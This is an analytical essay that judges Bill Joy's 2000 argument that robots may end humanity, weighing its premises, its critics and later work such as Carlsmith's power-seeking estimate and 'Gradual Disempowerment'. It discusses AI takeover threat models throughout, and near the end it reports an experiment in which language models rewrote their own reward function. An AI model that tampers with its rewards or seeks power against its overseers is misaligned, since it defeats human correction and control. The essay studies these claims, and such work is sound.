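# Does a Weak Argument for Human Extinction Deserve Attention? Judging Speculative Claims About the Future

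## Bill Joy's extinction argument and the three questions it raises

A speculative claim about the future rests mainly on reasoning, analogy or extrapolation, because direct evidence is missing. One example is the claim that machines will end the human species, which has never happened and which nobody would survive to record. Governments and researchers cannot wait for direct evidence of such a claim, but they also cannot act on every alarming story, so they need a way to judge the reasoning behind it. Logic, probability theory and the record of earlier forecasts provide the tools. An essay from 2000 is a good test case because its author, a well-informed engineer, reached an extreme conclusion through reasoning that at least one philosopher thought very poor.

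### The essay and what prompted it

In April 2000 the technology magazine *Wired* published Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. He had worked on the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and later on the programming language Java, so nobody could easily take him for an enemy of technology. He dated his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. He was sitting with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined them and resumed an argument with Searle from a conference panel. Kurzweil held that technical progress would speed up and that humans would become robots or fuse with them. Searle answered that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and it unsettled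 him to hear someone with Kurzweil's record present them as a near-term possibility.

Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described a future in which people come close to immortality by merging with machines. After reading it, Joy was sure that Kurzweil had understated the chance of a bad outcome. Around the same time, he found *Robot*, by Hans Moravec, a founder of Carnegie Mellon University's large robotics programme, who expected robots to succeed humanity. When Joy took these ideas to his friend Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

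Joy feared three technologies. Genetic engineering might let someone make a new plague. Nanotechnology, which means building devices at the scale of atoms, might release tiny replicators that smother the living world, an accident that specialists call "gray goo". Robotics might produce a species that displaces ours. In his account, the common danger is self-replication, because a bomb explodes only once, but something that copies itself can spread out of control after a single release. He added that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and guarded information, while the new technologies would require little more than knowledge, so small groups could use them. For the size of the danger, he relied on two estimates by other people, neither of which concerns robots alone. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity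 a better than even chance of getting through.

Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and, to that end, give up some lines of research. He had considered defensive shields but thought they would either take too long to build or be as dangerous as the things they guarded against. He cited biological weapons as a precedent, since the United States had given them up unilaterally before the 1972 treaty. He admitted that relinquishment would be harder to police because companies were now doing most of the work, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and commercial secrecy.

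### The two passages behind the robot argument

Much of Joy's case about robots rests on two quotations. The first is a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", quoted in Kurzweil's book, where the reader learns who wrote it only on turning the page. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but held that this was no reason to dismiss the argument. He was right, because who wrote a passage has no bearing on whether its conclusion follows from its premises.

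Kaczynski begins by postulating machines that can do everything better than humans can. Machines would then presumably do all the work, and human effort would be unnecessary. He then sets up a dilemma in which people either let the machines make their own decisions or keep control of them.

Kaczynski declines to guess how machines would behave if they made the decisions, and says only that humanity would be at their mercy. He imagines people drifting into this position, without a revolt or a deliberate handover of power. They would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions turned out better, until running society became too complex for any human to manage. Switching the machines off would then amount to suicide.

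If people instead keep control, ordinary people might still command their own cars and computers, but a tiny elite would command the large systems and no longer need anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might kill the rest of humanity. A humane one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until the mass of people died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might look after everyone, but engineer them to be content with hobbies in lives that had lost their purpose. Kaczynski compares these engineered people to domestic animals.

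Kaczynski does not predict human extinction in either half of the dilemma. In the first, he makes no prediction about survival, and in the second, the elite survives, whatever it does to everyone else. The passage is at least as much about dependence and lost freedom as about extinction.

The second quotation, from Moravec, introduces extinction itself. Ten million years ago, he writes, a sunken isthmus separated North and South America, and marsupials populated the south. When the isthmus rose, northern placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems crossed over and eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argues that superior robots would do the same to humans in a completely free marketplace. Robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond human reach. People who could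 not afford the necessities of life would die out.

That conclusion assumes a completely free marketplace, and Moravec himself says that we do not currently live in one. Governments collect taxes, which they could use to keep human beings in comfort on the output of robot labour, "perhaps for a long while". Joy quotes this qualification in full, but then reports Moravec's settled view that the robots will succeed us in the end.

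### The first replies

The essay attracted a good deal of attention. Sid Karin (2000), director of the supercomputing organisation NPACI, wrote in July that the article was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had repeated his concerns at forums sponsored by the Aspen Institute and on CNN. Kurzweil thought the warnings were not entirely new and attributed the attention to Joy's standing as a technologist.

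In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) argued that Joy focused on technology and ignored the courts, regulators, markets and protest movements that shape it, and that had already slowed nuclear power drastically. They also thought he treated very large steps, such as the one from self-copying peptides to a robot species, as small ones.

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) often defended Joy's view that the technologies were feasible, but disagreed with him about the remedy. He argued that abandoning whole fields would deprive the sick of treatments and drive the work underground, so he proposed regulation, technical defences and a "fine-grained" relinquishment of particular designs.

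The philosopher Max More was harsher. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) he charged Joy with ignorance of a decade of earlier work on these dangers and called relinquishment both unworkable and unethical. (More's own homework was not perfect. He has Kurzweil talking to Moravec in the conversation that alarmed Joy, where Joy names Searle.)

The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could make the judgments Joy wanted. In excerpts published in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he says that people cannot tell even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, and that faster chips are not necessarily smarter.

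These critics disagreed with different parts of Joy's argument. Kurzweil could accept most of the danger and still reject the policy, while Brown and Duguid doubted the reasoning that led Joy to the danger. A later critic supplied a convenient way to separate these issues.

### Three questions

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, concluded that the robot part of the essay fails. One of his objections is that Joy assumes a person is, at bottom, software that could move from one body to another. Bringsjord thinks the future may be dark, but that Joy's reasoning doesn't show that it will be, and that people would do better to fear what some of us may do with robots. In an interview for CIO's *AI researcher says amoral robots pose a danger to humanity*, he went further, saying he also worried about machines doing evil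 on their own and that "if we were to totally ignore this, we would cease to exist."

Bringsjord judged that Joy's argument was not good, that its conclusion might be probable, and that the claim deserved attention. These judgments don't contradict each other, because they answer separate questions.

Joy tends not to separate the questions. He asks, for example, whether people shouldn't proceed with great caution if extinction is "a likely, or even possible, outcome". A reader can accept the much weaker claim that extinction is possible without accepting that it is likely.

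### Whether the argument is good

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. For example, the argument "all metals sink in water, iron is a metal, so iron sinks in water" is valid but not sound, because sodium is a metal and floats. Its conclusion is still true, even though its first premise is false.

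Many respectable arguments are meant to be inductively strong rather than valid, which means that their premises, if true, would make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. For example, if a bus has come on time on 95 of the last 100 mornings, it will probably come on time tomorrow. Kaczynski's dilemma has roughly the form of a valid argument (one of two things must happen, and each leads to a bad outcome), so a critic has to challenge the premises. Moravec argues by analogy, and the strength of his argument depends on how closely robots and humans in a market resemble placentals and marsupials on a continent.

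A premise is unsupported when nobody has given good reason to believe it. This is easy to confuse with being refuted, which means there is good reason to reject it. Kaczynski postulates his all-capable machines without arguing for them, so that premise is unsupported in his text. To refute it, a critic would have to give some reason to think such machines will never exist.

It also matters whether an author is making a forecast or describing a scenario. A forecast asserts that something will happen, or will happen with a stated probability, and later events can show it to be wrong. A scenario describes how events might unfold if certain assumptions held, and its author need not believe that they will. Kaczynski's passage opens with a postulate, and Joy calls it a "dystopian scenario". Joy's suggestion that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030 is a forecast. Readers go wrong when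 they combine the vividness of the scenario with the confidence of the forecast and treat the two as one prediction.

Warnings complicate this further. Brown and Duguid argue that Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation, and H. G. Wells, who expected technology to crush society, helped prevent the futures they described by alarming people into action. They assert this without demonstrating it, but the general point is sound enough. If a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, the forecast will later look wrong.

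### Whether the conclusion is probable

A bad argument does not make its conclusion false. Suppose a neighbour tells you that your boiler will break down this winter, because trouble comes in threes and your fridge and washing machine have already gone. His reason is worthless, but your boiler may be eighteen years old, and boilers of that age often fail. His argument doesn't change the chance that yours will fail, which you would estimate by looking at the boiler and at the record of others like it. It would also be a mistake to conclude that your boiler is safe because his argument is bad. Logicians call this mistake the argument from fallacy.

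A conclusion's residual probability is the probability it still has after an argument for it turns out to be poor. It may be high or negligible, and no verdict that deals only with Joy's reasoning, including Bringsjord's, settles which.

### Levels of attention

The boiler example also shows why the third question is separate. A service visit is a small expense compared with a week without heating in January, so it may be worth booking one even if a breakdown is unlikely. Joy gives a more dramatic example. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried about a calculation by Edward Teller which suggested that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the danger at three in a million, and Teller later said that he could dismiss it entirely. The fear was groundless, but it was still right to check it. Conversely, Joy notes that humanity will almost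 certainly have to leave the Earth in about five billion years, but hardly anyone thinks this calls for action now.

A claim may deserve one degree of attention without deserving the next. The lowest degree is to set the claim aside and spend no more time on it unless something new turns up. The next is to examine it by reading the argument, testing its premises and doing whatever calculations are possible, as the physicists did in 1945. Brown and Duguid asked for about this much. In their first reply, they grant that each of the three technologies "deserves serious thought", and *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) adds that no one should doubt the importance of raising Joy's questions.

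Funding research goes further than examination, because it pays for sustained work on whether the danger is real and what might reduce it. Bringsjord's own proposal to use formal logic to constrain what robots do would need this kind of support. Preparing goes further still, and means building defences or institutions before the danger arrives while the activity itself continues. Examples include regulatory oversight and the technical "immune" responses that Kurzweil wanted for each technology, modelled on antivirus software.

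The last level is to restrict an activity, and restrictions vary widely in breadth. Kurzweil supported a guideline under which nanotechnologists would refrain from building anything that can replicate itself in a natural environment. That rules out one class of device. Joy wanted to rule out much more, and Kurzweil described their whole disagreement as one about the "granularity" of relinquishment. Each further step tends to do more harm if the claim turns out to be false, which is a reason to require stronger support for the claim before taking it. A restriction also has to work. Max More put the chances of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero and thought that a partial version would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to the rest, so he would have opposed Joy's policy even if he had shared Joy's estimate of the danger.

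## Reconstructing the argument and testing its premises

Joy mixes memoir, quotation and warning, and he never sets out his argument about robots in one place, so a reader who wants to judge it has to write it out first. It helps to start with the conclusion, ask what would have to be true for it to follow, and look in the text for each of those claims. If the conclusion needs a claim that Joy never states, the reader adds it and marks it as implicit.

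Numbering the claims lets two people find where they disagree. When the economist Bryan Caplan doubted the danger from AI, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave him a list of statements and asked which ones he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first item too full of jargon to judge. The claims therefore also have to be in plain words.

Premises come in different kinds, and each kind needs its own test. Observation can count for or against an empirical premise. A conceptual premise depends on what an idea such as "person" amounts to, so people test it by analysis and thought experiment. An evaluative premise concerns what is good or worth its cost. Joy's conclusion is roughly that robots will replace humanity and that people should therefore stop developing them, and it needs at least these premises:

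| | Premise | Stated? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By about 2030, computers will be powerful enough for human-level intelligence. | Explicit | Empirical |
| 2 | Engineers will use that power to build machines that do everything better than people. | Postulated by Kaczynski, implicit in Joy | Empirical |
| 3 | These machines will make improved copies of themselves. | Explicit | Empirical |
| 4 | People will depend on the machines so heavily that they cannot switch them off. | Explicit | Empirical |
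| 5 | Superior competitors displace inferior ones, and robots will compete with people. | Explicit | Empirical |
| 6 | No government will protect people from that competition for good. | Implicit | Empirical |
| 7 | A person is software that can move from one body to another. | Implicit | Conceptual |
| 8 | Losing humanity would be worse than losing the benefits of the technology. | Explicit | Evaluative |

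The first six premises form a chain that ends in displacement. The claim about software belongs to a different route, in which people gradually copy themselves into machines. The evaluative premise turns the forecast into a policy, and not everyone accepts it in the form Joy needs. Joy quotes his friend Danny Hillis, who would happily take a silicon body if it let him live to 200.

### Machines that do everything better

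Joy's evidence for intelligent machines is almost entirely about hardware. Until 1999 he thought chips would stop improving in about 2010. He then became persuaded by progress in molecular electronics, which builds circuits from individual molecules, that the improvement would last another thirty years. He expected machines to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000, and he considered that much power "sufficient to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec".

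This leaves out the step from computing power to ability. A fast computer still needs the right program, and Joy admits that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. He also remarks that engineers tend to overestimate their design abilities. He means this as a reason to expect the robots to go wrong, but it is just as much a reason to doubt that anyone will build them.

Dertouzos had made the same point about chips, and in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001) Kurzweil replied that machines were already getting smarter. His reply rebuts the claim that progress has stopped, but steady progress on some tasks doesn't show that machines will surpass people at all of them. Raj Reddy, who founded Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, challenged the premise on the grounds of funding. At a discussion reported in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, he predicted that none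 of the forecasts by Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true, because he did not see society investing the billions required. Companies have since invested far more than that in AI, so his objection no longer holds.

The word "all" makes the premise needlessly hard to defend. Machines could take over most decisions and production while remaining worse than people at comforting a child or telling a joke. A careful defender of Joy would claim only that machines will surpass people at the tasks that bring wealth and power.

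Joy then says it is "only a small step" from one intelligent robot to a self-copying species, but gives no reason. The statistician I. J. Good had given one in 1965, in a passage that Chalmers takes as his starting point in *The Singularity*. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. This supports the claim that designs would improve. It gives less support to the claim that physical robots would multiply, because they also need metals, factories and power. Software is easier to copy, since anyone with a spare computer can do it in minutes.

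### Persons as software

Bringsjord objects most directly to the claim that a person is software. He rejects computationalism, the view that the human mind is a kind of computation. He also points out that computationalism would not be enough for Joy's argument, because some computationalists hold that people are embodied creatures and not pure software. Joy needs a further premise to get from "the mind computes" to "the mind can change bodies", and Bringsjord thinks Joy, Moravec and Hillis all take it for granted.

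Bringsjord asks his readers whether they would accept an offer to be downloaded into a machine. He thinks that, to be reassured, a person would need a complete description, from the outside, of what it feels like to be that person, which many philosophers consider impossible. He acknowledges that downloading might work on some views of personal identity, such as Derek Parfit's, but replies that the issue is whether you would actually go through with it. Someone sitting on an atomic bomb with an hour to live might well say yes, but Bringsjord regards that as a different thought experiment.

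It is a good test of how firmly people believe in downloading, but a weaker test of whether it would work. Many people who accept that parachutes open would still refuse to jump.

Other critics tried to refute the premise outright. According to Scientific American's report, the computer scientist David Gelernter, the friend of Joy's whom Kaczynski's bomb had injured, told the audience that software moves from one computer to another but one person's mind cannot run on another person's brain. That is true of existing brains, but it doesn't rule out a machine built to imitate a particular brain. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil says computers have already emulated neurons, and even substantial clusters of them, in great detail, and he challenges his opponent to say where between a cluster and a brain this must stop. But even a perfect emulation might be a copy, with the original person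 left behind or dead.

*Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity* contains a more ambitious argument. Suppose somebody turns off Robby, a robotic person. One can argue that Robby still exists, as a vacuum cleaner does when it is off, or that he does not. These answers cannot both be right, so, according to the argument, the mistake was to suppose that a robot could be a person at all. A less drastic explanation is that our idea of a person is too vague to settle such cases. People disagree in much the same way about human beings in irreversible comas.

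Joy's essay does not support the premise, but this damages his argument less than Bringsjord suggests, because Joy doubts the premise himself. He asks what the chances are that we would still be "ourselves or even human" after being downloaded, and he thinks a robotic existence would probably be nothing like a human one. If people cannot move into machines but believe they can, they might end humanity by accident, by replacing themselves with convincing copies. In that scenario, Joy's fear depends on the premise being false. Extinction through competition does not involve the premise at all, since a robot could take people's food supply without containing anyone's mind.

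### Robots without free will

Bringsjord also denies that robots choose their actions. In *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots* (2020), Florence Simon describes his demonstration with PERI, a robot in his laboratory that holds a ball representing the Earth and can keep or drop it. In the first version, PERI's program determines which it does. In the second, a "prover" (a program that deduces conclusions from stored statements) works out which action is advisable, and PERI carries it out. Bringsjord holds that the robot is still not free, because people wrote the prover. Adding a random element would not make it free either, since chance would then determine the action.

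The philosopher John Sullins objected that upbringing and culture "program" human beings too, so by this standard people are not moral agents either. Simon sides with Bringsjord because nobody selects all of a child's genes, while programmers determine everything a robot can do. That last claim is less plausible now, because engineers train many systems on data and cannot list in advance what those systems will do.

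The dispute over free will matters less to Joy's argument than either side implies. Plagues and floods have no free will, yet they can kill many people. Similarly, if PERI held the real Earth and dropped it, whether it did so freely would make little difference to the inhabitants.

### Bringsjord's argument from fifty years of failure

In a note to his 2008 paper on Joy, Bringsjord adds a new argument against computationalism, which he numbers as his fourth:

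1. If computationalism is true, then a concerted worldwide effort by the best scientists to build machines with human cognitive power will succeed after *n* years, counting from 1950.
2. That effort has not succeeded after *n* years.
3. So computationalism is false.

He asked believers how many years of failure would shake their confidence and never got a number. He thought fifty was enough, especially since nobody had built a machine "able to converse at the level of a sharp toddler". But he said his case against Joy did not depend on this argument.

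The argument is valid, so whether it is sound depends on *n*, the number of years. Bringsjord says there must clearly be some *n* that makes it sound. But if computationalism is true, the argument's conclusion is false, and a valid argument with a false conclusion has at least one false premise, whatever the value of *n*. To insist that some *n* must make the argument sound is therefore to assume the conclusion.

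It works better as an argument about evidence. Long failure counts against computationalism to the extent that it would be surprising if computationalism were true. Joy did not expect computers to have human-level power until about 2030, so the failure is unsurprising on his timetable. Suppose the chance of no success by 2005 was 95 percent if computationalism is true and 100 percent if it is false. Someone who began 50 percent confident in computationalism should then lower that confidence to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.5), or about 49 percent. Fifty years of failure would have lowered the estimate by only about one percentage point. A computationalist who had expected success within twenty years would have had to lower it much more.

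Bringsjord's best illustration, the toddler, no longer works, because ordinary chatbots now converse on subjects that no toddler could follow. The fifty-year cutoff now looks arbitrary too. These conversations don't prove computationalism, since a machine may produce human-like conversation by different means from a human mind. They don't strictly refute the second premise either, because "the cognitive power of human beings" covers more than talk. Bringsjord's point that researchers are nowhere near understanding consciousness in machine terms also doesn't depend on conversation.

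Bringsjord has other grounds for his view. According to a biographical note from Aarhus University, he claims that "armchair" reasoning shows the human mind will always be superior to machines. In the slides for *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (Bringsjord, 2006), he says that Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can handle chess and locomotion but not ethical reasoning. Even if he is right, a machine limited to what Turing machines can do might still be a formidable competitor.

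### Dependence and "Gradual Disempowerment"

Kaczynski's claim that switching the machines off would amount to suicide may be true without being as alarming as it sounds. Switching off the electricity supply would also cause many deaths, yet engineers replace parts of it every day and governments decide who runs it. Kaczynski also needs to claim that the system would be too complex for people to change piece by piece.

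Even then, nothing follows about extinction, because Kaczynski declines to guess how the machines would behave. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, tries to fill this gap with a mechanism that critics can examine. He argues that military and economic pressure pushes designers towards systems that act roughly rationally in pursuit of their goals, and that such systems will behave harmfully unless people design them very carefully. A system with almost any goal does better if it protects itself and acquires resources, so it can harm people without hating them.

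If people keep control, Kaczynski expects an elite to find everyone else superfluous. *Bill Joy's Fears* replies that the modern economy seems to need "every warm body", citing the shortage of workers at the time. But Kaczynski was describing an economy that no longer needed workers, so a labour shortage in 2000, when the economy still needed them, is evidence about a different situation.

The most developed account of the drift into dependence is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. Like Kaczynski, they describe a gradual loss of control, but they attribute it to institutions needing people less rather than to complexity. Institutions respond to people partly because states need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and culture needs human authors and audiences. If AI systems can fill these roles, the institutions have less reason to serve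 people, even if elections and property rights formally remain. The losses would also reinforce one another, since those who gained economically could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and could amount to an existential catastrophe.

Critics answer that this argument underestimates what people could do with obedient and very capable machines. If an AI system reliably does what its owner wants, the owner can ask it whether he is losing influence and what to do about it. Voters who see the danger could tax the machines' output or reserve certain offices for humans while they still have the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each system loyal to its user does not solve the problem, because any company or country that holds back loses ground to its competitors. A government might see clearly where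 it was heading and still continue for fear of falling behind its rivals.

That reply shows why drift could happen, though not that it must. Countries have sometimes agreed to hold back together, as in the biological weapons treaty that Joy admired. *Gradual Disempowerment* repairs the weakest part of Kaczynski's passage, which gave no reason why dependence would harm people. Its argument still requires machines that can replace nearly all human labour, and its claim of irreversibility is as hard to establish as Kaczynski's.

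### Superior competitors

Moravec's analogy leaves out some important differences. The marsupials and the northern mammals lived off the same land, and neither could decide what the other became. People, by contrast, design robots, own them and make laws about them. Robots don't need pasture, but they do need energy and materials, and Moravec is right that people need these too.

Moravec says that the newcomers eliminated "almost all" the southern marsupials, but the exceptions complicate his analogy. Many species of opossum still live in South America, and one has spread north as far as Canada. Species often survive a superior competitor if they live differently enough from it. For the analogy to carry over, robots would have to take so much of the particular things people cannot live without that too little remained.

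Since Moravec concedes that taxes could protect people, the argument also needs the implicit claim that this protection will eventually fail. With permanent protection, humanity would survive even if the robots outcompeted people in every market. Neither Moravec nor Joy defends the claim in the passages Joy quotes.

### Where "could" becomes "will"

Reconstructing an argument also shows where its claims change in strength. Kaczynski first says that humanity "might easily permit itself to drift" into dependence. In the next sentence, he says people "will let machines make more of their decisions". A critical stage then "may be reached", when the machines "will be in effective control". The last "will" is justified because it describes what follows if the stage arrives, but a hurried reader easily forgets that it may not arrive.

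The same thing happens to Moravec's forecast, which was conditional on a completely free marketplace. Joy says Moravec believes that the robots "will eventually succeed us" and that humans "clearly face extinction". Some pages later, he says Moravec's view is that we "may well not survive", and nothing between the two passages explains the change.

Good's argument contains a similar jump. He says that an ultraintelligent machine *could* design better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But the machine might lack the materials, or its owners might stop it. Chalmers repairs this by adding "absent defeaters" to his own version, where a defeater is anything that prevents the expected development, such as a war or a decision not to proceed.

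The steps of an argument may each be possible without being possible together. Either of two horses could win a race, but not both. Even if each step is likely, the whole chain may be unlikely.

### Multiplying the premises

Suppose a reader gives each of the first six premises in the table a probability of 0.8, assuming in each case that the earlier ones are true. The probability that all six are true is the product of these numbers, about 0.26. So a reader can think each premise is probably true and still think that at least one of the six is probably false. Small differences in confidence have a large effect on the result, which rises to about 0.74 if each premise gets 0.95 instead.

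This is a useful check on a persuasive story, but it can also make the conclusion seem too unlikely. This can happen when someone estimates the probability of each claim without assuming the earlier ones are true. If two claims each have a probability of 0.5, but the second rises to 0.9 when the first is true, the probability that both are true is 0.45. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives only 0.25.

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50 percent chance of surviving each, and estimated his overall chance at about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. One surprising win does not refute a 2 percent forecast, but a candidate who has survived three stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fourth should be higher. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". Critics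 can make the same mistake when they cut a forecast into many small steps, since even twelve steps at 0.9 each give a combined probability of only 0.28.

In Joy's chain, an earlier step can make a later one more or less likely. If engineers build machines that surpass people at everything, it becomes more likely that those machines will design improved versions of themselves. But such machines would also frighten voters, making governments more likely to step in.

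The product also covers only one route. If the argument is valid, someone who accepts those numbers should give its conclusion a probability of at least 0.26, because the conclusion might come true in some other way. If three independent routes could lead to the same disaster, each with a probability of 0.1, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. That leaves a chance of about 0.27 that at least one leads to disaster. If the routes instead always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be only 0.1.

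Dertouzos would have objected to this whole exercise, since his *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000) calls it arrogant to suppose that human logic can anticipate the effects of our acts. If he is right, nobody, including Joy, can know whether robots will replace us, so his objection supports continuing the research no more than it supports stopping it.

### Carlsmith's explicit version

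The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith shows what Joy's argument might look like with its steps in the open. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he considers systems that can plan, understand the world strategically and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. He then gives a probability for each step by 2070, always assuming the steps before it:

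| Carlsmith's step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do. | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage. | 65% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole permanently loses power. | 40% |
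| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

These figures are personal judgments, not measurements, but they are useful because a critic can change one and see how the total changes. Someone who thinks safe systems will be very hard to build might raise the third figure from 40 to 80 percent, which doubles the total to about 10 percent. Someone who trusts governments to contain the damage can lower the fifth. Joy's readers cannot do this because he borrows Leslie's 30 percent without connecting it to his own premises about robots.

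Carlsmith also avoids several of the weaknesses in Joy's argument. He does not need machines that do *everything* better than humans, and he makes no claim about moving persons between bodies. He replaces the marsupial example with a version of Omohundro's reasoning that power is useful for almost any goal. His argument may still fail, especially at the steps to which he assigns a probability of 40 percent.

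### Testing the repaired version

A critic who refutes only Joy's version of the argument has not ruled out a better one. If a small change would meet the objection, somebody will soon make it, and the critic will have to start again. Looking for the best version also matters in practice, because the danger of extinction, if it exists, does not depend on how well a magazine essay described it.

Replacing the marsupial example with a mechanism and "everything" with "the tasks that bring power" makes the argument better. But the result is no longer quite Joy's argument, and its merits do not show that he reasoned well in 2000. The new premises also need their own evidence.

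Bringsjord's objections about software persons and free will do little damage to the repaired argument, which uses neither idea. His practical proposal does engage it, because it contradicts the premise that people cannot build powerful machines that behave well. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, cite Joy as saying that we can't ensure ethical behaviour. In their method, people first choose an ethical code and translate it into a deontic logic, a formal language for what is permitted, forbidden or required. They add general facts about the world and particular ones about the robot's surroundings, such as a hospital's floor plan. The robot may then act only if it can prove from all this that the action is permissible, and it turns to human overseers when the logic cannot settle a case. Bringsjord and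 his co-authors prefer proof to testing because a robot that has passed every test so far may still fail the next one.

A proof is only as reliable as its premises. If the robot wrongly believes that a patient is already dead, it can prove that switching off the ventilator is permissible. *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* contains a deeper objection, which is that an intelligent machine has to learn its own model of the world from experience, and what it learns is liable to override ethical rules that people have written in logic. The method also protects people only from robots whose makers adopt it, and Kulveit and colleagues would expect competition to discourage makers from doing so. Bringsjord and his co-authors see "no reason why the future can't be engineered" to prevent a robot takeover. That is a fair answer to anyone who calls the takeover inevitable,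 but they are claiming only that people could prevent it, not that they will.

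## Weighing the evidence that humans will become obsolete

We need to prevent a robot takeover only if one could happen, and in 2000 Joy had little evidence that one could. Far more evidence exists now, but people cite it to support very different conclusions. These differences are easy to miss because the word "obsolete" can stand for at least four claims.

### Four meanings of "obsolete"

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
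|---|---|
| Machines do particular tasks better than people. | Fair tests of machines against skilled people on those tasks |
| Human labour loses its market value. | Falling pay and employment where machines take over, with no comparable work appearing elsewhere |
| Humans lose control of important decisions. | Cases in which people try to correct or stop a system, or the institution that runs it, and fail |
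| Humans die out. | A worked-out route by which everyone dies, including people who hide, fight back or live far away |

Evidence that machines can outperform people at a task is not enough to show that people will become obsolete. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, yet people still pay to watch humans play. A machine may also do nine of the ten tasks in a job while a person does the tenth, perhaps for more money than before.

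Similarly, people can keep their power even if their labour loses its market value. Pensioners earn little from work, but they vote, own houses and often get the policies they want. Kulveit and colleagues may be right that such influence would fade if states no longer needed human workers, but wage figures alone can't establish this because it is a claim about institutions.

Losing control also doesn't mean dying out. Dogs have no say in how people run the world, yet there are hundreds of millions of them. For humans to go extinct, whoever took control would need the means to kill everyone, and either a reason to kill people or at least no reason to spare them.

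The fourth claim could also come true without the first three. An engineered plague could wipe out humanity while human workers were still in demand, so a strong job market is not evidence that humanity is safe from extinction.

Even people who know the subject well mix these claims up. On the Effective Altruism Forum, under Harris's summary of a paper sceptical about rapid AI progress, one commenter defended economic models in which growth speeds up enormously once AI can do most useful work. Another replied that even if this were true, we would need a further argument to show that AI could overpower us. The first commenter was defending something close to the second claim in the table, while the reply concerned the third and fourth.

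### Five kinds of support

Much of the evidence for all four claims consists of trends. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which world population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it had. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses this as a warning against extrapolating growth too far. Population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A trend is decent evidence about the near future, but to extend it much further, a forecaster needs some reason to think that whatever drives it will continue.

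A known mechanism can supply that reason, but we can't infer from it how strong the opposing forces are, and they may outweigh it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that better computer chips have long helped engineers design better chips. Despite this feedback loop, according to an economic study that Thorstad cites, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent vastly more on them.

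A historical analogy fails when its two cases differ in a way that affects the outcome, as marsupials and people do in Moravec's. Sceptics also use analogies, such as one cited by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They compare research on scheming AI to the ape-language studies of the 1970s to warn researchers against seeing human-like strategy where there may be none. This comparison is a good reason to check the controls in an AI experiment, but it can't show that the experiment is wrong.

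A single demonstration is enough to refute the claim that something cannot happen. Uuk and colleagues describe an experiment by Carson Denison and others, who trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to cheat in. Some of the models rewrote their own reward function (the code that scores their behaviour), although nobody had trained them to do that. They did so in fewer than 1 percent of cases, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour. The experiment shows that models can learn to tamper with their rewards, but not how often they would do so after ordinary training, which may not resemble these environments.

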